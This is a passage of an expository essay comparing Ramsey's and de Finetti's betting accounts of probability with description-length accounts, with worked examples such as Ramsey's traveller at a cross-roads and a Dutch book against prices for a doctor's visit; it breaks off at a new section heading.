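# Probability without a list of alternatives: the betting accounts of Ramsey and de Finetti compared with accounts based on description length

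## The question and what a probability space requires

Probability theory assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event, which here means a statement that will turn out true or false, though nobody yet knows which. The textbook version starts from a complete list of the things that might happen. Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about where the numbers come from, and part of that disagreement is about whether a person can give an event a probability when nobody can list everything that might have happened instead.

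*A Structural Model of Intuitive Probability* (Dessalles, 2006) illustrates the difficulty with a woman who notices that all six paragraphs on a page of the novel she is reading begin with the letter C. This strikes her as unlikely, so she must think the page could have been different, but it is unclear what the alternatives are. They might be other capital letters, other paragraphs, other pages or other novels.

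Her choice changes the number a great deal. If each paragraph opened independently with one of 26 equally likely letters, the probability of six C's would be about 1 in 309 million, and the probability of six copies of the same letter, whichever letter it is, would be about 1 in 12 million. If the novel had 300 such pages, the chance that at least one of them repeated a single letter six times would be about 1 in 40,000. She could defend any of these figures, but she had not settled on one before she saw the page. Dessalles adds that the same page is unique in countless ways that hardly anyone would care about. For example, it may be the only page ever printed with the words "excited", "deep", "talked" and "gone" one above the other on four adjacent lines.

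### Where the list enters

The standard definition comes from the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, which first appeared in German in 1933. In modern notation a probability space has three parts: a set Ω of possible outcomes, a collection F of subsets of Ω, and a function P that gives each subset in F a number. The subsets are the events, and an event happens when the actual outcome is one of its members. F has to be a field, which means that if it contains two events it also contains "one or the other", and if it contains an event it also contains that event's opposite. P has to meet three conditions:

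- P(A) is never negative.
- P(Ω) = 1.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen.

Mathematicians call the last condition additivity.

For one roll of a die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and F can be the collection of all 64 subsets of Ω. "Even" is the subset {2, 4, 6}. If each face has probability 1/6, additivity gives "even" a probability of 1/2. The axioms do not require each face to have probability 1/6. Infinitely many functions satisfy all three conditions on these 64 events, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* points out, and only one of them describes a fair die.

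The list must be complete because the condition P(Ω) = 1 amounts to certainty that one of the listed outcomes will occur. If the die can come to rest tilted against a book and the list omits that outcome, the six faces receive some probability that belongs to it. The list also fixes the meaning of "not a six". Within the space, it means {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which contains only the other listed outcomes.

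Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses after an observation, also depends on a full list, because Kolmogorov states it for hypotheses that together exhaust Ω. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory with three machines that make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4, 2 and 4 percent are faulty. The machines therefore make 40, 40 and 120 faulty items, and the probability that a faulty item came from the third is 120/200, or 0.6. If a fourth machine that nobody knew about also made 200 faulty items a day, that probability would drop to 120/400, or 0.3, without any change to the third machine.

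However, a complete list need not be detailed. The set {six, not six}, with its field of four events, satisfies every axiom. It is complete by logic alone, so nobody has to know what else a die can show. Kolmogorov left the choice of outcomes to the person applying the theory. In a short passage on experiments, he included in the set "all the variants which we regard a priori as possible", and he allowed that some of them might never occur. The axioms do not determine whose judgment of possibility to use or how finely to divide the outcomes.

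### Equal shares depend on the list

The oldest way to assign probabilities is to give every possibility the same probability. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, provided the cases are equally possible. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), gave the underlying rule its present name, the principle of indifference. Under this principle, alternatives have equal probability if a person knows no reason to favour one over another.

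This rule requires a list of alternatives, because it gives each of *n* alternatives a probability of 1/*n*. Even for a coin, it can be unclear what belongs on the list. If the relevant kind of event is "ways the coin could land", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) observes, then landing on its edge presumably belongs on the list with heads and tails, and a literal reading of the rule would give each a probability of one third.

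A worse problem is that most situations can be partitioned in more than one way. A partition is a set of alternatives of which exactly one must be true. Laplace discussed the chance of throwing heads at least once in two throws. D'Alembert had stopped counting as soon as heads appeared, which left three cases (heads; tails then heads; tails then tails) and a probability of 2/3. Laplace counted all four sequences of two throws and got 3/4. He could also get 3/4 from d'Alembert's list by giving "heads on the first throw" a weight of 1/2 and the other two cases 1/4 each. That is the right answer for a fair coin, but the weights come from knowing how coins behave.

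The philosopher John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, considers two coins on display when nobody has said how they got there. The probability of one head is 1/3 if "no heads", "one head" and "two heads" are equally probable, but 1/2 if the four arrangements of heads and tails are. If a collector laid the coins out to show both sides, one head is close to certain.

Keynes collected cases of this sort. An unseen book is either red or not red, so indifference gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each, and the three probabilities add up to more than 1. A man of unknown residence has a 2/3 chance of living in the British Isles if the alternatives are Great Britain, Ireland and France, but a 1/2 chance if they are the British Isles and France. The logician Jevons had assigned 1/2 to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", because he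 thought no other figure would be reasonable. Keynes wondered whether Jevons would also have assigned 1/2 to the statement that the coefficient is a perfect cube.

With continuous quantities, relisting can be a change of units. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adapts an example from Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. For the same cubes, the probability that a side is at most half a foot is 1/2 if one is indifferent over side lengths, 1/4 if over face areas, and 1/8 if over volumes.

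Keynes tried to save the principle of indifference by restricting it to finite partitions whose members cannot be split further. This rules out dividing the book's possible colours into "red" and "not red", because "not red" splits into blue and the rest. For a point on a line, he proposed cutting the line into a finite number of segments, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem of how to choose that number. Norton argues that colours have no finest division, and that dividing them into equal steps doesn't help either. The wavelength bands from 400 to 500 and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide, but in frequency they are about 150 and 70 terahertz wide.

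*How to be indifferent*, a recent article in the journal *Noûs*, defends the principle of indifference against the problem of multiple partitions. Norton prefers to keep indifference and drop additivity, so that under complete ignorance "one head" has the same value as each of the two ways of getting one head. These values are no longer probabilities. Anyone who wants to get probabilities from indifference needs to start with a partition.

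### Dessalles's charge against the betting accounts

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti based probability on the bets a person would accept instead of on counting equal cases. In Dessalles's summary, the subject sets the terms of a bet on an event without knowing whether the bet will be for or against it, so the terms reflect the subject's own estimate, and such estimates obey Kolmogorov's axioms. Dessalles objected that all the classical definitions, including these two, still require "explicit knowledge of all alternatives", even though betting seems to remove the need for a list. He asked, "How can non-omniscient beings assign probability at all?" De Finetti's slogan that probability does not exist places probability in the observer's ignorance, but on Dessalles's reading the observer must still know the complete set of things to be ignorant about.

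In the 2006 paper, Dessalles goes straight from that question to the example of the page of C's. He does not show step by step why the betting procedure needs a list, so his argument depends mostly on the example. He also wanted a model of how people judge rarity, including the rarity of one-off events.

He and others have repeated the contrast since. *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss* (2011) describes his theory as considering single events and "never sets of alternatives". In *Unexpectedness and Bayes' Rule*, Sileno and Dessalles note that Bayes' rule presupposes a measurable space of events. They suggest that the rule may be a special case of a more general pattern of inference, which can also be expressed in terms of complexity.

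### What may be missing

"All alternatives" can mean several things, and a person may lack one of them while having the rest.

Someone who wonders whether an unseen book is red may not know which other colours publishers use. Red and not red still form a complete partition, and this person lacks only a list of the colours that "not red" covers.

Drawing marbles from a bag of unknown colours is harder, because the person has no list of the kinds of thing that may turn up and may not have a word for the next one. Keynes faced this difficulty in trying to justify induction, the inference from past cases to new ones. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he had to assume that the qualities of things fall into a finite number of independent groups. If their variety were unlimited, we could not even begin to infer from a long record of A's accompanied by B how likely B is the next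 time A occurs.

Theories can be missing from a list of alternatives, just as the fourth machine was missing from the list for the factory. A scientist may have three explanations for a result when the true explanation is one that nobody has proposed. After the fourth machine is discovered, a faulty item is still three times as likely to have come from the third machine as from the first, but the probability that it came from the third is no longer 0.6.

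The page of C's has more to do with which features would have counted as remarkable. A patient reader could in principle list every page that a printer can print and still have no list of the patterns that would have caught her eye. This matters for the principle Kolmogorov used to connect small probabilities with experience, which holds that one can be practically certain an event with a very small probability will not happen in a single trial. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, points out that the principle works only if somebody picks the event before the trial, and the woman with the novel picked hers afterwards.

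Laplace had already seen part of this. He wrote that people sort possible events into classes and call a class extraordinary when it has very few members. Drawing the one white ball from an urn of a million seems extraordinary because we think of the balls as white or black, but drawing the number 475813 from a million numbers does not, because we have not put that number in a class of its own. When letters on a table spell "Constantinople", we suspect that a person arranged them, but we would not if no language used the word. Laplace gave no rule for this sorting, and Dessalles (2008), in *Simplicity Theory and Probability*, looks for one. If six coins thrown on the floor land in a straight, evenly spaced line, probability theory can assign this a probability once someone has declared that alignment is what counts, but Dessalles asks "who says what is salient"?

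### Two families of answer

Ramsey, in 1926, and de Finetti, independently, founded the betting family. Keynes had held that people can perceive, by a kind of logical intuition, how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Ramsey replied that he perceived nothing of the sort. For the betting family, a probability is the price at which a person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The prices must be coherent, which means that no set of bets at those prices is certain to lose money. The person who sets the prices has to supply whatever list of alternatives this requires. Dessalles's charge raises a dispute about how much of a list a person needs to price a single ticket.

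The other family of accounts derives probabilities from the lengths of descriptions, counted in binary digits. Ray Solomonoff, Jorma Rissanen and Dessalles all treat each digit like the flip of a coin, although they differ over which lengths to use. Dessalles wrote that probability then stops being a measure of the subject's ignorance and depends on the subject's ability to describe the object. Kolmogorov moved some way in this direction. Vovk notes that Kolmogorov, in the preface to the 1974 second Russian edition of his book, acknowledged a limitation in what he had written about probability and experience, and referred readers to his papers of the 1960s on information. The choice of language affects which things have short descriptions. Solomonoff used the programs of a computing machine, and Dessalles replaced the machine with a model of how people analyse what they see.

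A list of alternatives might therefore come from the person who bets, the designer of a game, a statistician's model or the language of description. This report compares both families of accounts on seven cases, from Ramsey's traveller at a cross-roads to a lottery draw of 1-2-3-4-5-6, by identifying which list the probability uses and where it comes from.

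## Ramsey's measure of belief at a cross-roads

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, treated probability as the logic of partial belief. He thought that believing something to the extent of two-thirds meant nothing unless someone could say how to measure a belief. He proposed to measure it by how far a person is prepared to act on it, rather than by the strength of the accompanying feeling, because people have hardly any feeling about the things they take for granted. The person need not be acting on the belief at the time. Ramsey compared this to calling arsenic a poison because it would kill anyone who ate it, whether or not anyone does.

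### How far the traveller would walk

Ramsey imagined being at a cross-roads without knowing the way, but rather thinking that one of the two roads is right. The traveller sets off along that road and keeps an eye out for someone to ask. He then sees a person half a mile away over the fields. Whether he crosses the fields depends on how inconvenient the walk is, how bad it would be to continue on the wrong road, and how confident he is. The more confident he is, the less far he will walk, so Ramsey used the distance as a measure of his confidence. The calculation has five quantities:

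- r is the value to the traveller of arriving at the right destination.
- w is the value to him of arriving at the wrong one.
- f(x) is the disadvantage of walking x yards to ask.
- d is the greatest distance he would be willing to walk.
- p is the degree of his belief that he is on the right road.

Ramsey assumed for the moment that these values are numbers that one can add and subtract. He also assumed that people act on what mathematicians call expectation, which multiplies the value of each result by the degree of belief in it and adds up the products. To explain this, he supposed that the traveller faces the same choice n times and is on the right road in np of them. If he never asks, the total value is npr + n(1 − p)w. If he walks x yards to ask each time, he always ends up in the right place, and the total is nr − nf(x). Asking is therefore better when

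f(x) < (r − w)(1 − p).

At the distance d he is just willing to walk, so the two sides are equal. Rearranging gives

p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

Suppose the right destination is worth 100 to the traveller and the wrong one 40, and the longest walk he would accept to ask the way has a disadvantage of 15. The wrong destination is worth 60 less than the right one, so p, his degree of belief that he is on the right road, is 1 − 15/60, or 0.75. As a check, carrying on without asking has an expected value of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85, and asking is worth 100 − 15 = 85. If he believed to degree 0.9 that he was on the right road, he would accept a walk with a disadvantage of at most 6.

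The only alternatives in this calculation are that the road is right and that it isn't. The traveller has to put a single value, w, on being wrong, but he does not have to divide up the ways in which the road could be wrong. If he thinks the wrong road could end at an inn or a marsh, w must average over them, but if the marsh has never occurred to him, w leaves it out. The omission does not distort the measurement, because the distance he would walk depends on the values he actually has. An onlooker who knew about the marsh and put w at −60 would wrongly calculate a degree of belief of about 0.91 from the same walk.

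### The trouble with money

The established way to measure a belief was to offer a bet and find the lowest odds the person would accept. Ramsey considered this "fundamentally sound" but not general enough, and necessarily inexact. It is inexact partly because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many, and partly because some people enjoy the excitement of a bet and others dislike it. The offer may also change the person's opinion, much as an electric charge used to measure a field disturbs that field. Small stakes keep the value of a pound nearly constant, but then people may not bother to think about the bet.

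A further difficulty is that a prize can be worth more if the event happens than if it does not. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, gives the example of hot chocolate, which is delightful on a cold evening and sickly in the heat of summer. Someone who would give up a lot for a cup of chocolate on condition that tomorrow is cold may be confident of cold weather, or may just like chocolate more when it is cold.

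Ramsey wanted his method to cover any choice, since he thought we are in a sense betting all our lives. Someone who goes to the station, for example, is betting that a train will run. Ramsey therefore replaced money with outcomes that include everything a person might care about.

### Building the scale

In the general method, an experimenter offers a person a choice between options, for example α for certain, or β if p is true and γ if p is false. Here p is any event (Ramsey's word was "proposition"), and each Greek letter stands for both a possible world, meaning a complete course of events, and the value of that world to the person.

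A choice between such options depends on both beliefs and values, and at the start the experimenter knows neither. Ramsey's solution was to first find an event that the person believes to degree 1/2, and only then measure values. The event has to be what he called ethically neutral, meaning that two worlds that differ only in whether the event happens are always equally good in the person's eyes. The usual example is the fall of a coin that nobody has bet on.

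Let q be an ethically neutral event, and suppose the person prefers α to β. The experimenter offers "α if q, β if not-q" and "β if q, α if not-q". If the person has no preference between these options, Ramsey says that they believe q to degree 1/2. The reason is that, if b is the degree of belief in q, equal expectations require

αb + β(1 − b) = βb + α(1 − b),

and since α and β have different values, b can only be 1/2.

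The experimenter can now use q to compare differences in value. If the person is indifferent between "α if q, δ if not-q" and "β if q, γ if not-q", then α + δ = β + γ, so the step from β to α is as large as the step from δ to γ. In Bradley's reconstruction, the experimenter gives two worlds the values 0 and 1, finds a world halfway between them, and keeps halving the intervals until the scale is fine enough. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. Ramsey listed eight axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for the method to work. One requires an ethically neutral event believed to degree 1/2, and another requires a world exactly halfway in value between any two others.

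With a scale of values, the experimenter can measure belief in any event p, neutral or not. If the person is indifferent between α for certain and "β if p, γ if not-p", the degree of belief in p is

(α − γ)/(β − γ).

Ramsey added in a footnote that β must include the truth of p and γ its falsity, which solves the problem with the hot chocolate. At the cross-roads β is 100, γ is 40 and α is 85, so the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75 again. If β is worth 1 and γ is worth 0, α is the price of a ticket on p.

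This measurement takes only four worlds. The experimenter finds one worth 70, halfway between 40 and 100, and then one worth 85, halfway between 70 and 100. The person compares the world worth 85 with the option on p. Not-p appears only as the condition for receiving γ, and the experimenter never asks what might happen instead of p.

Other theories of this kind start from a longer list. The philosopher Elliott explains in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* that the statistician Leonard Savage represented an action by its consequence in each of a set of states of the world that form a partition. Elliott considers Ramsey's options too simple for a general theory of decision, because most choices have more than two or three possible consequences. But he thinks they are enough to explain how beliefs can have numerical degrees.

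### Laws for beliefs in several events

Ramsey next defined the degree of belief in p given q. Roughly, it expresses the odds at which the person would now bet on p if the bet were to be valid only if q is true. He derived four laws:

- The degrees of belief in p and in not-p add up to 1.
- The degrees of belief in p given q and in not-p given q add up to 1.
- The degree of belief in "p and q" is the degree of belief in p multiplied by the degree of belief in q given p.
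- The degrees of belief in "p and q" and in "p and not-q" add up to the degree of belief in p.

Ramsey wrote that anyone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on the wording of the options. Such a person "could have a book made against him by a cunning better" and would lose whatever happened. Ramsey did not spell out the argument, which de Finetti later made precise.

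Kolmogorov's additivity condition follows from the last law. If p and r cannot both happen, "p or r" divides into the case where p is true and the case where p is false, which is just r. The degree of belief in "p or r" is therefore the sum of the degrees of belief in p and in r. Nobody has to list the possible outcomes first, because the person's partition comes from the events they have opinions about. Two events give at most four combinations of true and false, and ten events give at most 1,024.

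It is less clear that Ramsey proved the first law. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that his definition of degree of belief already assumes it. His method does not let someone give p 0.5 and not-p 0.3 and keep 0.2 for possibilities they have not thought of, because p is either true or false in those possibilities too. The main entry, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, also doubts that he showed the laws to be conditions of consistency. Some of his axioms, such as the one about ethically neutral events, are not plausible requirements of consistency.

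The laws don't determine whether the traveller's 0.75 was a sensible figure. Ramsey thought that a person's initial expectation of drawing a white ball from an urn could be any value consistent with their other beliefs, so he could remove the principle of indifference from logic altogether. He asked how anyone could divide the spectrum into equally probable bands on logical grounds, which is the difficulty Norton raises about colours. Ramsey didn't calculate probabilities by counting alternatives, so a finer list of alternatives doesn't by itself change them.

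### Lumping the answers together

Ramsey discussed long lists of alternatives only briefly. He had "nothing useful to say" about degrees of belief when there are infinitely many alternatives, and he doubted that the mind can contemplate more than a finite number. A person can consider a question with infinitely many possible answers, but to think about the answers the mind "must lump them into a finite number of groups". His example was that we can discuss how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow without considering whether it will rise every morning forever. He said we are all more certain of tomorrow's sunrise than of not throwing a double six on the first attempt, so our degree of belief in it is above 35/36.

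This is a good reply to Dessalles if his charge is that a person needs a detailed list. To use a group, a person has to be able to tell whether an answer belongs to it, which doesn't require knowing all its members. "The sun does not rise tomorrow" is one group, and nobody needs to list the catastrophes it covers. Ramsey was writing about lists too long to contemplate, but the same reply works for a short list with unknown items, because the person can put these items into "not-p" without having names for them.

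However, Ramsey's account does not explain how people choose the groups, and it gives no rule for choosing them. The traveller had a question about the road before he saw anyone to ask, but the woman with the page of C's had no question until she saw the page. She cannot lump the other pages together as "not like this one" until she has settled what "like this one" means. Ramsey can say how her belief in a group must fit with her other beliefs only after she has picked the group.

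### Does ranking worlds bring the list back?

Dessalles could object that Ramsey's prizes already contain a list of alternatives. Ramsey's general method begins with an experimenter who has "the power of the Almighty" and discovers how the subject ranks "all possible courses of the world". Dessalles asked how beings who are not omniscient can assign probabilities, and someone who can rank every possible world seems close to omniscient. Ramsey's axioms strengthen the objection because they imply that there is always another world halfway in value between two others, and so infinitely many worlds to rank.

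The full ranking guarantees that the method works for every event and every pair of worlds, though the four worlds above are enough to measure one belief to two decimal places. But even one complete world is a problem for the traveller. γ is a world in which the road is wrong, and if it is complete, it also specifies where the road goes, who lives there and everything else. Ramsey assumed that the ratio would be the same for all suitable choices of α, β and γ, so the traveller needs to consider only one way of being wrong. He still has to understand a description of a whole world, including things for which he may have no words.

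Ramsey could not have used complete worlds as outcomes throughout. To find an event q believed to degree 1/2, the experimenter offers a choice between two options: α if q is true and β if q is false, or β if q is true and α if q is false. A complete world already settles whether q is true, so α could not be a possible outcome of both options. Ramsey said in a footnote that α and β must therefore be undefined enough to be compatible with q being true and with q being false. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, calls such outcomes "near-worlds" because they leave only one question open.

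Ramsey defended the scheme as an idealisation. He called it "a very schematic version of the situation in real life" and said that measurement in physics also needs "a certain amount of hypothesis or fiction". He thought the psychology behind it, in which people always do what they think most likely to get them what they want, was false but still useful, like Newtonian mechanics. He did not work out the mathematical details because that would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, he gave up the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

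This is a fair defence against the complaint that real people's preferences are untidy, but a weaker answer to Dessalles, because the idealisation assumes away the limitation he was asking about. A physicist who ignores friction can usually add it later and show that the result changes only a little. Ramsey's defenders need to show that his method still works when the outcomes are descriptions that a person can understand.

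Bradley takes a step in this direction by treating Ramsey's worlds as propositions that are fully specific only about what matters to the person. The traveller's outcomes might then specify where he ends up and how tired he is, but not the weather on Mars. Ramsey also assumed that, for every value, there is a world with that value in which p is true and another in which p is false. Bradley argues that this assumption is inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework. He instead assumes that for any propositions P and Q, some further circumstance R would make "P and R" exactly as good as Q.

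The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised a related objection. To persuade someone that you can make tomorrow sunny if a coin lands heads and snowy if it lands tails, you have to greatly change the beliefs you wanted to measure. Ramsey had made the same complaint about money bets. Bradley suggests asking people what they would prefer if such options were available, without persuading them that they are. This gives up on measuring belief purely from observed choices, but people no longer have to believe that the experimenter is all-powerful.

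Elliott's 2017 theorem removes ethical neutrality. Even a coin toss fails to be neutral if it has to make no difference to the value of any statement at all. He considers the statement "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it does not and I get kicked in the shins". It is compatible with both results, but anyone who learned that it was true would care a great deal how the coin had landed. His solution is to use different worlds of equal value in the two options. Suppose that two worlds are worth 100 to the person, one with heads and one with tails, and that two more are worth 40, again one with each. The person chooses between these options:

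- the 100 world with heads if the coin lands heads, and the 40 world with tails if it lands tails
- the 40 world with heads if the coin lands heads, and the 100 world with tails if it lands tails

Indifference again implies a degree of belief of 1/2, and every prize is compatible with the condition for receiving it. The coin may matter to any degree in other worlds.

In this theorem, the list of events can consist of just one event, its opposite, the certain event and the impossible event. But when the outcomes are worlds, there are infinitely many of them, and Elliott concedes that they are too fine-grained for anyone to conceive or describe fully. He also gives a version in which the outcomes are propositions.

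In his later book, Elliott sets out a form of Ramsey's theorem with finitely many events and consequences. Each consequence has to imply the condition under which the person would receive it, but it does not have to be a complete world. The theorem does not need a consequence halfway in value between every two others, because an option that gives either of them with a degree of belief of 1/2 can take its place. However, finitely many consequences allow only finitely many different degrees of belief, so a finer measurement needs more consequences.

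This answers most of the objection from whole worlds. "I arrive at the right destination" and "I arrive at the wrong one" can be consequences, and the traveller can value the second without knowing where the wrong road goes. The experimenter still has to supply a list of prizes, but that list can be complete for this purpose even if nobody knows all the ways p could be false.

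## De Finetti's prices for a handful of events

Ramsey built a scale of values before he measured any belief, and that scale brought whole possible worlds into his method. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used sums of money instead. He asked a person to name prices for a few events and then worked out which prices for other events would be consistent with those.

*Probabilism* (de Finetti 1989), an essay first published in Italian in 1931, includes an example that de Finetti took from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Someone has sent for a doctor. This person assigns a probability of 9/10 to the doctor coming, and 1/3 to the doctor curing the illness if he comes. The probability that he comes and cures it is then 9/10 × 1/3, or 3/10.

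The example is more useful here if the patient can also recover without the doctor. Let A be "the patient recovers by Sunday" and B be "the doctor visits today", and suppose the patient's sister sets the prices.

### Prices and sure losses

De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, starts with a person who thinks 30 lire is the right price for a bet that pays 100 lire if some event happens. This person must be willing to buy or sell the bet at that ratio, for any amount up to some practical limit. They would promise 10, 100 or 1,000 lire to anyone who paid them 3, 30 or 300, and would pay the same prices for the same promises. The price of a ticket that pays 1 lira if the event happens is therefore 0.30 lire. The other party chooses who buys and sets the stake, which is the amount paid if the event happens.

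A Dutch book is a set of bets at a person's own prices that loses them money whatever happens, and prices are coherent if they allow no Dutch book. De Finetti used the example of a competition that a player can win, draw or lose. If someone prices these results at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, an opponent can buy a ticket that pays 100 lire on each result, spending 90 lire in total, and is certain to collect 100. If the prices are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent can sell all three tickets for 110 lire and pay out only 100. De Finetti concluded that the three prices have to add up to 1.

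The opponent who buys all three tickets is sure to profit only if the list of results is complete. If the organisers can abandon the match, in which case no ticket pays, he may lose his 90 lire. Prices of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 are then coherent, with 0.10 left for "no result". When the prices add up to 1.10, the opponent who sells all three tickets profits even if the list is incomplete, because at most one ticket can pay and an abandoned match only increases his profit. Someone who has overlooked a possibility can therefore discover that prices adding up to 1.10 are too high, but may wrongly conclude that prices adding up to 0.90 are too low.

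The sister does not have this problem with A and B, because each of them either happens or does not. But she can still be incoherent. Suppose she prices A at 0.6, B at 0.5 and "A and B" at 0.05. An opponent sells her one ticket on A and one on B, and buys a ticket on "A and B" from her. She pays 1.10 and receives 0.05, so she is down 1.05 before anything happens.

| What happens | Her tickets pay her | She pays the opponent | Her final result |
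|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visits and the patient recovers | 2 | 1 | −0.05 |
| The patient recovers without a visit | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| The doctor visits and the patient does not recover | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1.05 |

The opponent can arrange this without any opinion about the doctor or the illness.

### Why coherent prices are probabilities

De Finetti's Dutch book theorem connects coherence with the ordinary rules of probability. In the version that Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, proves, a person has priced a finite number of events, and exactly one of these statements is true:

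- Some choice of stakes makes the person lose money in every possible case.
- Someone could give each possible case a weight, with no weight negative and all the weights adding up to 1, so that the price of every event equals the total weight of the cases in which it happens.

Additivity, which Kolmogorov assumed, is therefore a consequence of coherence, at least for finitely many events at a time.

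To see why the theorem holds, number the cases and the events. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the prices, and let vᵢⱼ be 1 if event j happens in case i and 0 if it does not. Let sⱼ be the stake on event j, positive if the person sells the ticket and negative if they buy it. In case i the person gains

s₁(p₁ − vᵢ₁) + s₂(p₂ − vᵢ₂) + … + sₙ(pₙ − vᵢₙ).

If suitable weights exist, we can use them to average the gains over all the cases. The average of vᵢⱼ is the total weight of the cases in which event j happens, which is pⱼ. Each term therefore averages to zero, and so does the whole gain. A gain that averages to zero cannot be negative in every case, so there is no Dutch book.

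The other half of the proof has to produce a Dutch book whenever no suitable weights exist. Mundici gets it from Gordan's theorem, a result about matrices that he proves with geometry. For the sister's three events, each case is a point whose three coordinates are 1 or 0 according to whether A, B and "A and B" happen. The four points are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and their weighted averages fill a solid with four corners. Her prices are also a point, (0.6, 0.5, 0.05), which lies outside the solid, so a plane can separate it from the solid.

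Adding the first two coordinates and subtracting the third gives one such plane. The result is at most 1 at every corner of the solid, but 1.05 at her prices. The opponent therefore sells her the bets with plus signs, A and B, and buys the bet with the minus sign, "A and B". She loses at least 0.05.

If she priced "A and B" at 0.3 instead, suitable weights would be 0.3 for a visit with recovery, 0.3 for recovery alone, 0.2 for a visit alone and 0.2 for neither.

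The theorem is about prices, and applying it to beliefs takes a further step, which Colin Elliot (2019) calls the Dutch book argument in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*. (He is not the Elliott who revised Ramsey's theorem.) The argument treats a person's degrees of belief as their betting prices and concludes that the beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Elliot finds the argument compelling but not obvious, and he criticises the supposed link between a person's prices and their feeling of uncertainty.

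### Which cases the person has to check

With *n* priced events, there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and fewer when some combinations are contradictory. Adding "A and B" to the sister's list gives three events and eight combinations, of which only the four in the table are possible.

The meaning of the events determines which combinations are possible. If A had been "the doctor cures the patient on his visit today", a cure without a visit would be impossible and only three cases would be left. The sister's prices of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B would then be incoherent, because an opponent could sell her the bet on A, buy the bet on B from her, and gain at least 0.1 whatever happened.

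Logical consistency is a special case of coherence. Mundici shows that if someone prices several statements at 1 each, the prices are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together. De Finetti thought of probability theory as a kind of logic for this reason. Logic lets us conclude from "Socrates is a tree" and "trees are snakes" that Socrates is a snake, and objecting to the premises is not the logician's job. Similarly, the sister can use probability theory to find that her prices are incoherent, but not that 0.6 is too optimistic.

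As in Ramsey's method, she does not have to list the ways in which B could fail, because "not B" covers them all. De Finetti distrusted longer lists, and he explained why in objecting to his compatriot Cantelli, who had represented events as figures in a plane and their probabilities as areas. A figure is made up of points, which suggests that there are indivisible elementary cases, but any event E can be divided into "E and A" and "E and not-A" using another event A. De Finetti allowed talk of elementary cases only relative to a problem, as the members of the most detailed partition of interest for it.

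De Finetti's account directly answers the charge that the betting accounts require explicit knowledge of all alternatives. Keynes needed alternatives that could not be split so that he could assign them equal probabilities. De Finetti thought no such alternatives existed, and his account did not depend on them.

The sister can also add to her list later. If someone points out that the doctor might have a flat tyre, she can split each of her four cases in two, and her prices for A and B will still be coherent if they were coherent before. Mundici proves in general that whether a set of prices is coherent does not depend on the size of the collection of events that contains them. Coherent prices for a few events can be extended to every event in an infinite collection. For infinite collections, his proof relies on a form of the axiom of choice, so it shows that an extension exists without giving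 a way to write it down, which nobody needs in order to bet on the doctor.

She does have to understand how her own events are related. If she doesn't notice that two tickets describe the same event in different words, she may price them differently and lose money for certain. Seeing these relations is easy with a handful of events about a doctor, but it would be hard if the events were difficult mathematical statements.

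### What two prices imply about a third

De Finetti's "fundamental theorem of probability" concerns someone who has coherent prices for some events and wants to price another. The prices that keep the whole set coherent form an interval, which includes its end points and may be a single number.

Suppose the sister has priced A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and now considers "A and B". If she gives it the price x, the weights of the four cases must be:

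- x for a visit and recovery
- 0.6 − x for recovery without a visit
- 0.5 − x for a visit without recovery
- x − 0.1 for neither.

The last weight is 1 minus the sum of the other three. None of the weights can be negative, so x must be at least 0.1 and at most 0.5. At 0.1 she is sure that at least one of the two events will happen, and at 0.5 she is sure that the patient will recover if the doctor comes. Her earlier price of 0.05 was below this interval, which is why it allowed a Dutch book.

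The width of the interval depends on how closely the new event is related to the old ones. "Not A" must cost exactly 0.4. "A or B" can cost anything from 0.6 to 1. A breakdown that would keep the doctor away can cost anything from 0 to 0.5, and an event with no logical connection to A or B can have any price from 0 to 1.

Each price she sets can limit her choice of the next. Once she has priced "A and B" at 0.3, the price of "A or B" has to be 0.8. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, add that she can reach the same pairs of prices whichever of two events she prices first.

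In his 1931 essay, de Finetti applied the same arithmetic to a numerologist who is convinced that 7 and 39 will come up in a lottery draw. If the numerologist gives the numbers probabilities of 9/10 and 8/10, he has to give a probability of at least 7/10 to both coming up.

The theorem helps a person whose list is incomplete. If the old prices are coherent, the interval is never empty, so the sister can price any new event someone describes to her without changing the prices she already has. The theorem is less helpful for choosing the new price, and it gives her no guidance when the new event has no logical connection to the old ones.

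### Whether ignorance fixes the number

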